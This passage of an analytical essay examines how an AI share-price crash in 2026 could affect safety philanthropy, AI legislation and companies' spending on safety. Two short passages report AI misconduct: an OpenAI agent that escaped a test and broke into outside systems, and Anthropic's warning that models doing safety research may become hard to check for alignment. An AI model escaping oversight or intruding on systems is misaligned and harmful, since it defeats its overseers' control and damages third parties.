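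Charities lost the grants they were expecting, and some also risked having to repay money they had already spent. When a company fails, the people managing its bankruptcy can often recover payments it made while insolvent. Effective Ventures, a charity group that then included 80,000 Hours, repaid $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The bankruptcy managers also went to court for information about $6.5 million that FTX had paid to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group.

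Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, paused most new grants aimed at humanity's long-term future, including AI safety grants. It resumed in January 2023 but set a higher bar for approval. Many promising projects had lost their funder and were competing for the remaining money, so each dollar could do more good. Open Philanthropy also had less to give, since Meta's shares had lost about two-thirds of their value during 2022.

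Meta's shares had returned to a record high by January 2024, so this part of the funding squeeze could ease within about a year. The reputational damage lasted longer. The Next Web's *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* described effective altruism as "still recovering" in the summer of 2026, more than three and a half years after the collapse.

An ordinary fall in share prices should be easier to survive. Charities could keep the grants they already received. Kaufman told Transformer that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back gifts of shares that Anthropic's employees had earned legitimately. Cash from a company close to insolvency would be riskier, because creditors can sometimes challenge such gifts. Charities can also follow a share price and adjust their plans as it falls, whereas FTX's grantees had about a week's notice.

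Donors who aren't forced to sell can also wait for prices to recover. FTX couldn't wait, because it was bankrupt and had to repay creditors. It had paid $500 million for roughly 8 percent of Anthropic, and its bankruptcy managers sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Even after dilution, that stake would now be worth tens of billions of dollars. A donor who has borrowed against AI shares could similarly be forced to sell at a bad time.

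Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Having several funders protects a charity against one donor's fraud or change of mind, but much less against a crash if all its donors own AI shares.

### Should AI safety donors own AI shares?

Some donors own AI shares as a form of mission hedging. An example shows how this works and why Todd and Ellen should want very different investments.

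A donor has $100 million and thinks there is a 50 percent chance of an AI boom and a 50 percent chance of a bust. In a boom, AI companies prosper and AI advances quickly. In a bust, neither happens. For 50 cents, investors can buy a claim that pays $1 only in a boom or one that pays $1 only in a bust.

The donor also has logarithmic utility, so each doubling of the donor's money does the same amount of extra good. For each future, let p be its probability, v how valuable money is in that future, q the price of a claim that pays $1 if that future happens, and w the wealth the donor will have. The donor chooses w for each future to maximise the sum of p × v × ln(w) across all futures. The total cost of the claims, which is the sum of q × w, must equal $100 million.

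When the donor has split the money in the best way, moving a dollar from one kind of claim to the other can't increase their utility. A dollar spent on claims for one future buys 1/q dollars there, and each of those adds p × v/w to the donor's utility. So p × v/(q × w) must be the same in both futures, which makes w proportional to p × v/q. The donor should have more money in a future if it is more likely, if money does more good there, or if claims for it are cheaper.

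On the first view, money matters more in a boom, because dangerous AI is closer and there is less time to prepare. On the second, it matters more in a bust, because campaigners could restrict AI companies while they are weak. Suppose the first side thinks money is three times as valuable in a boom as in a bust, and the second side thinks the reverse. Suppose also that AI shares rise by 50% in a boom and fall by 50% in a bust.

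| Donor | Money in a boom | Money in a bust | How to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| First view | $150 million | $50 million | Put all $100 million in AI shares |
| Money equally useful in both | $100 million | $100 million | Hold cash |
| Second view | $50 million | $150 million | Keep the cash and sell $100 million of AI shares short |

Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return them. If the price halves, the second donor, who sold the shares for $100 million, buys them back for $50 million and keeps the difference. If the price rises by half, the donor loses $50 million.

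Insurance against a crash usually costs more than the odds justify, because most investors want extra money when markets fall. If a claim that pays $1 in a bust costs 60 cents and one that pays $1 in a boom costs 40 cents, the second donor can afford only $125 million in a bust and $62.5 million in a boom. The first donor gets $187.5 million in a boom and about $42 million in a bust. Ellen's portfolio therefore costs more to hold than Todd's, even if both are equally right about the future.

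A dollar is worth the same to a charity whoever gives it, so donors should consider how much money the whole field would have in each future. The example leaves out what other donors give. In the earlier estimate, AI safety received $800 million a year without a crash and $240 million after an 80 percent fall, a ratio of 3.3 to 1. The first view's weights justify only 3 to 1. So even donors who agree with Todd have little reason to buy more AI shares, because Anthropic's staff and founders already own so many. Donors who think money is equally useful in both futures should prefer investments that hold up in a crash.

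This conclusion depends on Anthropic's money reaching AI safety. If it doesn't, the field would be less exposed to AI shares, and Todd's case for owning them would be stronger.

Timing matters too, because shares that nobody can sell until May 2027 can't fund a safety project that needs money in February. One of Todd's readers worried that AI shares would soar only a few months before AI became uncontrollable, leaving almost no time to spend the gains. Todd replied that donors might still do a lot of good with money after transformative AI arrives, as long as its arrival doesn't end in disaster.

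### Whose money to refuse

Todd defended owning AI shares despite the conflict of interest because they might outperform the whole market tenfold. That gain matters less than it sounds if each doubling of the money does the same amount of good, since going from $100 million to $1 billion would then add no more good than going from $10 million to $100 million. The gain could still outweigh a mild conflict of interest, but perhaps not one that kept donors from supporting the most useful policies.

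Readers also disagreed about what a neutral investment would be. One thought a whole-market index fund was neutral enough, since it reflects the economy. Another pointed out that such funds hold a lot of AI shares, so a truly neutral donor would have to exclude those shares or even bet against them.

The conflict is most serious for organisations that check AI companies' work. Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing, as Holden Karnofsky has noted. Karnofsky led work on the latest version of the policy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

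METR, which has one of the stricter rules, told Transformer that it doesn't take money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. In practice it has usually been stricter still, turning down donations to protect "our actual and perceived impartiality". Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, does accept money from large AI developers. As of March, the Center for AI Safety, MIRI and the research group FAR AI had no published policies on donations from those companies' staff.

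Rules against accepting donations from AI companies can't remove every financial link to them. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses donations from leading AI companies and their employees. But Transformer's main funder is Coefficient, whose biggest donors were early investors in Anthropic.

Groups that want to stop AI development don't expect much money from Anthropic's staff anyway. Holly Elmore, head of PauseAI US, has accused even Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Relations between Anthropic and parts of the safety community have since got worse. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day the company listed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many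 researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely to "get everyone killed".

Strict rules against taking money from AI companies are easiest to keep while other donors are generous. If a crash cut Coefficient's grants, an organisation like METR might have to choose between laying off staff and accepting money from the companies whose models it evaluates.

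## Would the public and lawmakers lose interest or turn on AI companies?

If governments funded the kind of independent testing METR does, or made AI companies pay for it, a fall in donations would matter less. Todd and Leicht doubt that a crash would make lawmakers more willing to do this, because they expect AI's dangers to seem less urgent as prices fall. But Ellen expects people to turn on AI companies and lawmakers to follow.

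Both predictions could come true because they mostly concern different laws. People could stop worrying that AI might kill everyone and still be furious about their pensions or electricity bills.

### How crashes have led to laws

Congress passed several of the most important US financial laws after market collapses. The Securities Act of 1933 made companies disclose their finances before selling shares to the public, and a second act in 1934 created a regulator for the stock market. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 put new limits on banks.

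| Law | Time from share-price peak to signing | Scandal behind it | Was the text ready? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities acts of 1933 and 1934 | 3 years 9 months; 4 years 9 months | Senate hearings on how bankers had behaved during the boom | Partly: the drafters of the 1933 act borrowed from British company law |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | 2 years 5 months | Accounting fraud at Enron and WorldCom | Largely: many of its ideas were older |
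| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | 2 years 9 months | Reckless mortgage lending and the bank bailouts | Partly: some major provisions came from existing proposals |

Congress took more than two years to pass a law after each peak, but it could move fast once a scandal or an election prompted it. Franklin Roosevelt signed the 1933 act 12 weeks after becoming president. George W. Bush signed Sarbanes-Oxley five weeks after WorldCom, a telecom company, admitted hiding $3.8 billion of costs.

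This timing is awkward for Ellen, who wants to restrict AI companies while they are weak. If a law took as long to follow Nvidia's peak in October 2026, it would come between March 2029 and July 2031. A credit-led bust lasting two or three years might be over by then. Campaigners would need a scandal early in the bust, or a bill Congress was already considering.

Having a text ready helps, but it can also produce bad laws. Romano (2005), in *Quack Corporate Governance*, argued that Sarbanes-Oxley met a political need but would do little to protect investors. For example, the act required independent directors to oversee company audits, although none of the studies Romano reviewed had found that companies with such directors performed better. Romano has since proposed an "iron law", under which major financial laws always follow a crisis and lawmakers in a hurry adopt whatever proposals advocates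 already have ready. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* applies this to two parts of Dodd-Frank, a ban on banks trading for their own profit and a new consumer finance bureau. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed something like the bureau in 2007, before the worst of the crisis.

*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) disputes this account. It examines seven major US financial laws passed between 1913 and 2020 and finds that close elections, a pandemic and even a large bank merger also set off major legislation. Nobody could have reliably predicted which events would do so. Advocates rarely got their proposals through without large changes, because they had to assemble temporary coalitions whose members all wanted something. That is encouraging for a campaign like Ellen's, which depends on such a coalition, but less so for anyone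 who expects a particular text to pass largely unchanged.

Judging crashes by the laws that followed them is also misleading, because many crashes produce no important law. US shares fell by more than a fifth in one day in October 1987, and Congress passed nothing comparable to the acts of the 1930s. The falls in Nvidia's share price in 2018 and 2022 didn't lead to laws restricting AI either. A repricing that hurts only shareholders would probably have little effect on legislation, but fraud, bailouts or heavy job losses could have a large one.

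### What Congress would find on the shelf

All the laws in the table dealt with financial harm, because lawmakers were trying to fix what had visibly gone wrong. Sarbanes-Oxley followed a collapse in internet and telecom shares, but it covered accounts and auditors and did nothing about the dangers of the internet itself, such as hacking or the loss of privacy.

Ramzanali's policy paper for an AI crash mostly fits this pattern. According to the summary in The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble*, he wants Congress to restrict circular financing, expand unemployment insurance and create jobs programmes, and he wants prosecutors to use existing fraud laws. Federally funded research centres would buy data centres from bankrupt owners and give the public access to their computing power. None of these measures would require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, and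 cheap public computing power could even help some developers.

His most drastic proposal could slow the leading companies by accident. He would force companies to choose between developing AI software and owning the chips and data centres that run it, much as the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banks from investment banks. Google does both, so it would have to sell one of the two businesses. The separated businesses could still trade, though, so the developer could rent the same computing power as before.

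Several AI safety bills have also already been drafted, so advocates could offer them to lawmakers after a crash. Unlike Ramzanali, though, they would have to explain why falling share prices are a reason to pass a bill about dangerous models.

### Why such laws weaken

Even a good law may not last. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, Coffee (2012) describes a cycle he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". Investors are numerous and scattered, so in normal times a small, well-funded industry out-lobbies them. A crisis makes them angry enough for an ambitious politician to organise them, and Congress passes a law. Then the anger fades and the industry regains its lobbying advantage. Regulators write soft rules and enforce them half-heartedly, and eventually Congress repeals parts of the law.

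An industry can keep lobbying heavily through a crisis. Type Investigations (2013) reported that some 3,000 lobbyists worked on the Dodd-Frank bill, or nearly six for every member of Congress. Banks could afford lobbying on this scale even though taxpayers had just rescued them, and Google and Microsoft could surely do the same after a crash.

Coffee's *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018) traces what happened to Dodd-Frank after it passed. Congress turned towards deregulation in 2012, less than two years later. Regulators drafted rules on bankers' bonuses but never adopted them. Congress also raised the size at which a bank faces the closest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Coffee thinks the original figure was probably too low and the new one may be too high, but his main point is that few voters care about such a number, so lobbyists can change it with little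 public notice.

AI laws have similar weak points. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer. Better algorithms made the threshold less effective without any lobbying.

The laws of the 1930s lasted about half a century before deregulation removed many of their provisions. Coffee suggests that the 1929 crash produced more vivid villains than the 2008 crisis did, and that the new laws dealt directly with what they had done. After 2008 the public hated bailouts but had only a vague idea of who was to blame. Coffee calls the prevention of financial collapse a "political orphan". Limits on risky lending were unpopular because borrowers like easy credit, so even groups that usually defended investors sometimes sided with the banks.

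Rules against AI catastrophes could be left without defenders for much the same reasons. They protect everyone a little from something that may never happen, and they could delay products that people like. Lobbyists could also weaken the rules just before they are most needed. If a bust ended in 2029 and the lobbying took two years, the rules would be weakest in 2031, when developers might be using the chips and ideas saved up during the bust.

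Coffee found less backsliding in Europe, where no single party or election can change the European Union's direction. Europe passed its reforms more slowly, but by 2018 it had undone far less of them. He also mentions a law, passed after an English share bubble in 1720, that banned companies from selling shares without a royal charter. The South Sea Company, whose shares were at the centre of the bubble, supported the law because it would eliminate competitors. After a crash, large AI companies might likewise support rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

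### Would hard times push AI risk aside?

The failure of American climate legislation in 2010 is a warning for advocates of laws against long-term risks. In June 2009 the House of Representatives narrowly passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions. Senate leaders gave up on it in July 2010, when unemployment was above 9 percent. Congress could still pass laws during the slump, and President Obama signed Dodd-Frank that same week. But Dodd-Frank responded to a financial crisis that people had just lived through, while the climate bill addressed a danger that lay mostly in the future.

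In April 2010, an explosion on a drilling rig caused the largest oil spill ever in US waters, but the Senate still didn't pass the climate bill. So even a dramatic accident may not persuade lawmakers to deal with a long-term danger, although an oil spill is a different problem from climate change.

Still, the bill had problems besides unemployment and might have failed in a boom too. It would have raised energy prices, and senators from coal states opposed it. Most Senate bills need 60 of the 100 votes, and Democrats had lost their sixtieth seat in January.

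AI laws could also fare better in a recession than climate laws, because many people think restricting AI would protect jobs, whereas a cap on emissions looked like a threat to them. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll in which about eight in ten US adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his biggest worry was self-driving trucks taking his job. Rising unemployment would probably make people like him more supportive of restrictions, even if they stopped thinking about extinction.

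A recession would strengthen the argument against new AI rules too. Most adults in the poll also considered economic growth highly important, and AI companies could say that a weak economy needs investment more than new rules. People would find this hard to believe if they blamed the recession on AI companies' reckless borrowing, but they might accept it if the recession had another cause.

Coffee cites Anthony Downs, who in 1972 coined the term "issue-attention cycle" for the rise and fall of public interest in a problem. Downs argued that only a crisis that captivates the public can overcome the inertia of lawmakers and the power of interest groups to block laws. If so, a crash could work against AI safety by giving the public a different crisis to think about.

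### Congress in the autumn of 2026

In the first week of December, after this autumn's fall in AI shares, members of Congress published the most demanding AI safety proposals so far. This is early evidence that Todd and Leicht's prediction doesn't hold for short falls, since it implied that lawmakers would become less interested in AI's dangers in October and November.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three AI bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

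- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Regulators could also limit how fast a developer's models become more capable. Developers would be liable if their models did unintended harm to outsiders.
- The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The Trump administration already does something similar without a law.
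- The revised FRONTIER Act prescribes the least and sets no binding federal safety standards.

None of these would override stronger state laws. In June, by contrast, a draft called the Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

But the dates suggest that falling prices had little to do with the change in Washington. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces it to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose hacking abilities were far ahead of anything before it. Until then, Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing security risks from AI. In July an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into several outside systems, including Hugging Face's (Tech Policy Press, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 21 July, the day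 OpenAI admitted responsibility, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing frontier models. Two days later a bipartisan group of House members introduced the original FRONTIER Act, only seven weeks after its text first appeared as part of the Great American AI Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

By mid-September, three weeks before Nvidia's shares peaked, there was what *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) called a panic. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. On 16 September, a coalition led by groups such as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory safety standards and independent audits, citing the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts.

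Interest in AI was therefore already very high before prices fell, and the December proposals had probably been in preparation for some time. The selloff didn't stop this momentum, which is modest evidence against Leicht's fear that talk of a burst bubble would quickly discredit the subject.

But Leicht also thought a small burst might be productive if serious people kept their credibility, because it could separate the debate about AI policy from the success of AI products. Some of the worst risks come from unreleased models that companies use internally. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face fits his argument, since one of the models it used was an unreleased prototype.

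Interest doesn't always lead to legislation, however. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate had three prominent proposals and no timetable for a vote on any of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The December proposals will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

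They will then have a Democratic majority but will still need Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature, and Trump has resisted slowing AI for fear of losing ground to China. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original FRONTIER Act, hasn't signed on to the revised version. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in March 2027, most of its rules wouldn't start until September 2028. If companies responded as Coffee says they did to Dodd-Frank, they could be well on the way to weakening the rules by then.

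### Data centres and Nvidia

Voters expressed their anger at AI companies more directly on 3 November, when they sided against data centres in most of the local ballots on the subject. This looks like the backlash Ellen predicted, but it too began before the crash, since organisers have to get a measure onto the ballot well before election day. The technology analyst Dan Ives listed the backlash among the causes of the selloff, in a note quoted by Croucher, so politics may have pushed prices down rather than falling prices causing the backlash.

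Croucher also cites research finding that data centres raise electricity prices, more for households than for businesses, and suggests that slower building might ease the political pressure. A bust could therefore calm some of the people Ellen hopes to recruit, because a town has little reason to campaign against a data centre that nobody is going to build. The exception would be places where a power company had spent heavily to supply a data centre that never opened, and tried to recover the cost from its other customers.

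The trouble at Nvidia is closer to the scandals that led to earlier laws. In the first week of December, members of both parties attacked Jensen Huang at House and Senate hearings over chips that allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he hadn't known, but Representative Brian Mast accused him of "very willful blindness". Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings once Democrats control Congress.

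Huang is a much more vivid figure than anyone the public could name after the 2008 financial crisis, and Nvidia has admitted weaknesses in its financial reporting. But lawmakers' accusations against him concern exports and honesty. If Congress legislates on those issues, it will tighten export controls or disclosure rules. Stricter export controls could slow Chinese developers, but they wouldn't require American developers to test their models.

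### What the polls can show

Polls taken before the selloff found widespread concern about AI. In September, 73 percent of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were concerned about a threat to human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Ortutay and Sanders reported that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

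Americans were still gloomy about AI in polls published during and after the selloff. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 16 November 2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. In early December, a poll for Transformer found that voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown.

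Comparing these results can't measure the effect of the crash, because the pollsters asked different questions. As Roser points out, wording matters a good deal. Over a third of Pew's respondents chose a middle answer, which some other surveys don't offer. Surveys published in November may also have been conducted weeks or months earlier.

Polls suggest that worry about AI doesn't simply follow share prices. AI shares rose enormously between 2023 and 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that over the same period, the proportion of liberals worried that AI would end humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent, while among conservatives it hardly moved, from 45 to 44 percent. If rising prices had made the danger seem more real, conservatives should have become more worried too.

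The growing gap between the parties may matter more than any effect of the crash. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious in a poll from 18–21 September, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. Leicht wrote in 2025 that safety laws had no natural supporters on either side. They may now be gaining them on the left, which would help in the new Congress but could make the laws easier for a later Republican one to repeal.

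Even identical polls from September and late November wouldn't show whether the selloff changed public opinion about AI, because so much else happened in between. AI-assisted cyberattacks became more common, safety staff resigned from AI companies with public warnings, and an election changed control of Congress. The Economist/YouGov (2026) polled 1,623 US citizens from 20 to 23 November, starting on the worst day of the selloff. It asked about the pace of AI and its regulation, but also about an air traffic control outage and whether a cyberattack had caused it. People stranded at airports that week might well have wanted stricter rules on AI regardless of the selloff.

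The autumn downturn was also mild, which makes it a weak test of Todd and Leicht's prediction. Prices had been falling for two months, but models were still improving and people kept seeing new evidence of what AI could do. In a bust caused by slowing AI progress, they would see much less of that evidence, and the prediction would be far more plausible.

### Which laws a crash would favour

The financial laws of the past century and the events of 2026 suggest that a crash would help some kinds of law much more than others.

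| Kind of law | Likely effect of a crash | What else would help it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Investor protection, such as disclosure of hidden debts or limits on circular financing | Strongly positive | Fraud, or large losses in ordinary people's pensions |
| Conditions on government rescues | Positive, but only if a company needs rescuing | Anger at bailouts |
| Worker protection | Positive if unemployment rises | Job losses that people blame on AI |
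| Limits on data centres | Mixed, since less building means fewer local disputes | High electricity bills |
| Testing and licensing of advanced models | Little effect in a repricing, negative in a capability-led bust | Accidents, cyberattacks and visible advances in AI |

Ellen's broad coalition would have its best chance with the first three. Most people in AI safety care more about the last, and an incident like the one in July would probably help more with that than any fall in share prices. Even a complete freeze in the credit markets might not give senators a new reason to worry about what a model can do.

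Disclosure rules might serve both aims. Listed US companies, which now include Anthropic, already have to tell investors about serious cyberattacks. If a crash led Congress to rewrite what AI companies must disclose, advocates could ask it to include cases where a model escaped its developer's control. Investors have good reason to want that information, since a developer may have to pay for the damage. A disclosure rule wouldn't let a regulator block a dangerous model, but it would make such incidents harder to hide. These incidents have done more than anything else this year to get safety bills written.

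## What AI companies and governments would do when money is short

Until Congress passes such laws, safety at American AI companies will depend mostly on how much they choose to spend on it. A bust would tempt them to spend less. Economists have studied how companies in other industries respond to that temptation.

### Do companies cut safety when money is short?

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) examined 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Rose compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating costs) in the previous year, allowing for differences such as flight length and Alaskan weather. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger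 when she compared each airline only with its own past, so it isn't just because good managers both make money and prevent accidents.

Most of the effect came from smaller airlines, for which the same rise in margin went with roughly 15 to 20 percent fewer accidents. For the largest airlines, it made no clear difference. Rose suggested this may be because regulators watch the largest airlines more closely or because those airlines can raise money more easily.

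Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, used injury records from 25,380 workplaces belonging to 2,251 American companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets, its injury rate was 5.6 percent higher the next year. Debt and injuries might have a common cause, so they also studied three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a tax break on foreign profits, swings in the oil price, and the credit freeze of 2007–08. From these events, they estimated that a one standard deviation change in cash flow changes injury rates by 8 to 12 percent.

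The largest of these estimates came from the credit freeze, the event most like a credit-led bust. Companies with a lot of debt falling due in 2008 had more injuries than similar companies with less. But this was the least reliable test, because injury rates in the two groups were already following different trends before the freeze.

Cohn and Wardlaw think safety is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. Lenders can add to the pressure to cut it. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplaces became more dangerous after companies broke the terms of their loans, which gave creditors the power to press for savings.

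Booms can be dangerous too. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that when the price of a metal rose by 1 percent, American mines producing it had 0.15 percent more injuries per worker and broke 0.13 percent more safety rules. The mines had more money, but each hour spent on training meant giving up more valuable output. When the price rose only for a different metal, mined elsewhere by the same owner, a mine's injuries fell. That mine could share in the extra cash but had no added reason to hurry.

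AI developers face a similar choice, because the chips and engineers they use for safety tests could serve customers instead. How a bust affects safety would therefore depend on what caused it.

| Scenario | Cash for safety work | What the same chips and staff could earn elsewhere | Likely effect on safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repricing | Little changed | A lot | Little change |
| Credit-led bust | Falls | A lot, since customers still want more | Deepest cuts |
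| Revenue-led bust | Falls | Less, since some chips stand idle | Staff cuts, but more computing power to spare |
| Capability-led bust | Falls | Less | Similar, with less urgency about new dangers |

How close a company is to its targets may also affect how safely it operates. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that a study of 133 American airlines found they were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Managers close to a target may be the most tempted to save a little on maintenance. By that logic, an AI developer narrowly missing its sales forecast could be more careless than one in deep trouble.

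These effects are mostly modest, and they come from industries where companies pay for many of their own accidents. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's market value was about 6 percent lower after a large rise in injuries. The worst AI accidents would mainly hurt outsiders, so a developer has less reason to prevent them. But some safety work helps sell the product, since customers want models that follow instructions and protect confidential information. Cuts would probably fall hardest on research into dangers that customers haven't yet encountered. They would also be hard to notice, because AI has no equivalent of aviation's accident rate per million departures.

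### Safety teams in past cuts

Outsiders rarely learn how much of a developer's staff or computing power goes to safety. The best-known figure comes from July 2023, when OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. It closed the team less than a year later. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, said when he resigned that the team had struggled to get computing power and that the company was putting products first. OpenAI had no trouble attracting investors at the time, but it had more profitable uses for scarce resources.

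Other companies cut ethics and responsibility teams when money was tighter. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, while its share price was collapsing. In early 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts, Microsoft laid off the last members of an ethics team that once had about 30 people. It was adding OpenAI's models to its products at the same time. But Microsoft kept the separate office that writes its rules for responsible AI, and both disbanded teams dealt more with everyday harms than with catastrophes. A list of closures also exaggerates the risk, because companies that keep their safety teams through a downturn don't make the news.

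OpenAI now has formal protection against such decisions. Its nonprofit foundation appoints every director, and a foundation committee can veto decisions that affect safety. Fortune (2026) described a paper whose author doubts that the directors are any more constrained than they were in 2023. In November of that year, the board fired Sam Altman, most of the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he returned within days. The directors who had tried to remove him for the sake of safety lost their seats. In a bust, staff would have even more reason to accept a job at a rich company, so a veto that threatened OpenAI's income could be just as hard to enforce.

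### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under Delaware law, only fairly large shareholders can sue to enforce that balance. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company chooses most of the board.

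However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. In a cash crisis, the people deciding between safety and income would therefore own a lot of Anthropic shares, even if the founders have pledged to give most of theirs away.

Mowshowitz also noted that Anthropic doesn't plan to slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research. He thought the company had played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. It may have done so partly because the document was meant to sell shares.

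The warnings in the prospectus are also weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave, since companies list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. But one warning is directly relevant to a downturn. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic said its models do a growing share of its safety research and that it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. Replacing more safety researchers with models would save money, but it would leave fewer people able to tell whether the models were doing the work honestly.

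Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing, by Mowshowitz's count, and took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026, so it could pay its safety staff through a long bust. But it has also promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, which is about 12 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. If its sales stopped growing, those contracts would soon put pressure on the rest of its spending.

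### Fewer rivals, in more of a hurry

A bust would probably leave fewer companies building the most capable models. American antitrust authorities are more willing to accept a merger if one of the companies would otherwise fail and has no better buyer. A rich company can also absorb a weaker one without formally buying it. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection and paid to license its models. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion the previous summer.

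Having fewer rivals makes it easier to be careful. Suppose a developer wants to spend three more months testing a model, and each rival has a 20 percent chance of releasing a similar one in that time. The chance that at least one rival releases first is 67 percent with five rivals and 36 percent with two.

But this assumes the developer has enough cash to wait. If it has four months of cash left and needs revenue from the new model to raise more, it will probably release early even if it has few rivals. Listed companies also have to report their results every quarter. Charles and colleagues cite earlier research in which pressure to meet earnings expectations led to more workplace injuries, and Anthropic now faces that pressure too.

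Companies would probably rush at first, while they were fighting to survive, and compete more calmly only after some had failed. Google and Microsoft could wait more easily because they have other income, much as the large airlines Rose studied could. But they might not wait, since Microsoft cut its ethics team even when it wasn't short of money.

A merger could also weaken safety promises. A developer's safety policy is mostly voluntary, so a company that bought its models could drop the policy unless a regulator or bankruptcy court required otherwise.

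### How China's position differs

A worldwide bust would hurt Chinese developers too. Alibaba and Tencent can fund AI from their other businesses, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, but many smaller developers need outside investors. Chinese AI shares were already falling steeply before the worst of the American selloff.

Chinese state money would offset some of the lost investment, but the chip fund that China's government set up in 2024 has only 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), just over 1 percent of what the eight big American spenders are expected to invest from 2026 to 2028. Export controls matter more, because they often leave Chinese developers short of advanced chips even when they have money. Losing some of that money would therefore slow them less than it would slow an American company that can buy as many chips as it can pay for.

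An American bust could thus narrow the gap with China. American developers would surely point this out when they asked for help or argued against new rules. State funding wouldn't necessarily make Chinese AI safer. China already requires developers to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public, but the assessment deals largely with what the chatbot may say about politics.

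### Why a government might step in

Competition with China and the risk to ordinary people's savings are both reasons for a government rescue. In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali points out that much of the money in private credit comes from pension plans, life insurers and retirement accounts. He distinguishes a bust that mainly hurts the technology industry from one that spreads to the whole economy. In the milder case, cloud companies stop building, lay off workers and pause research, and some of their suppliers go bankrupt.

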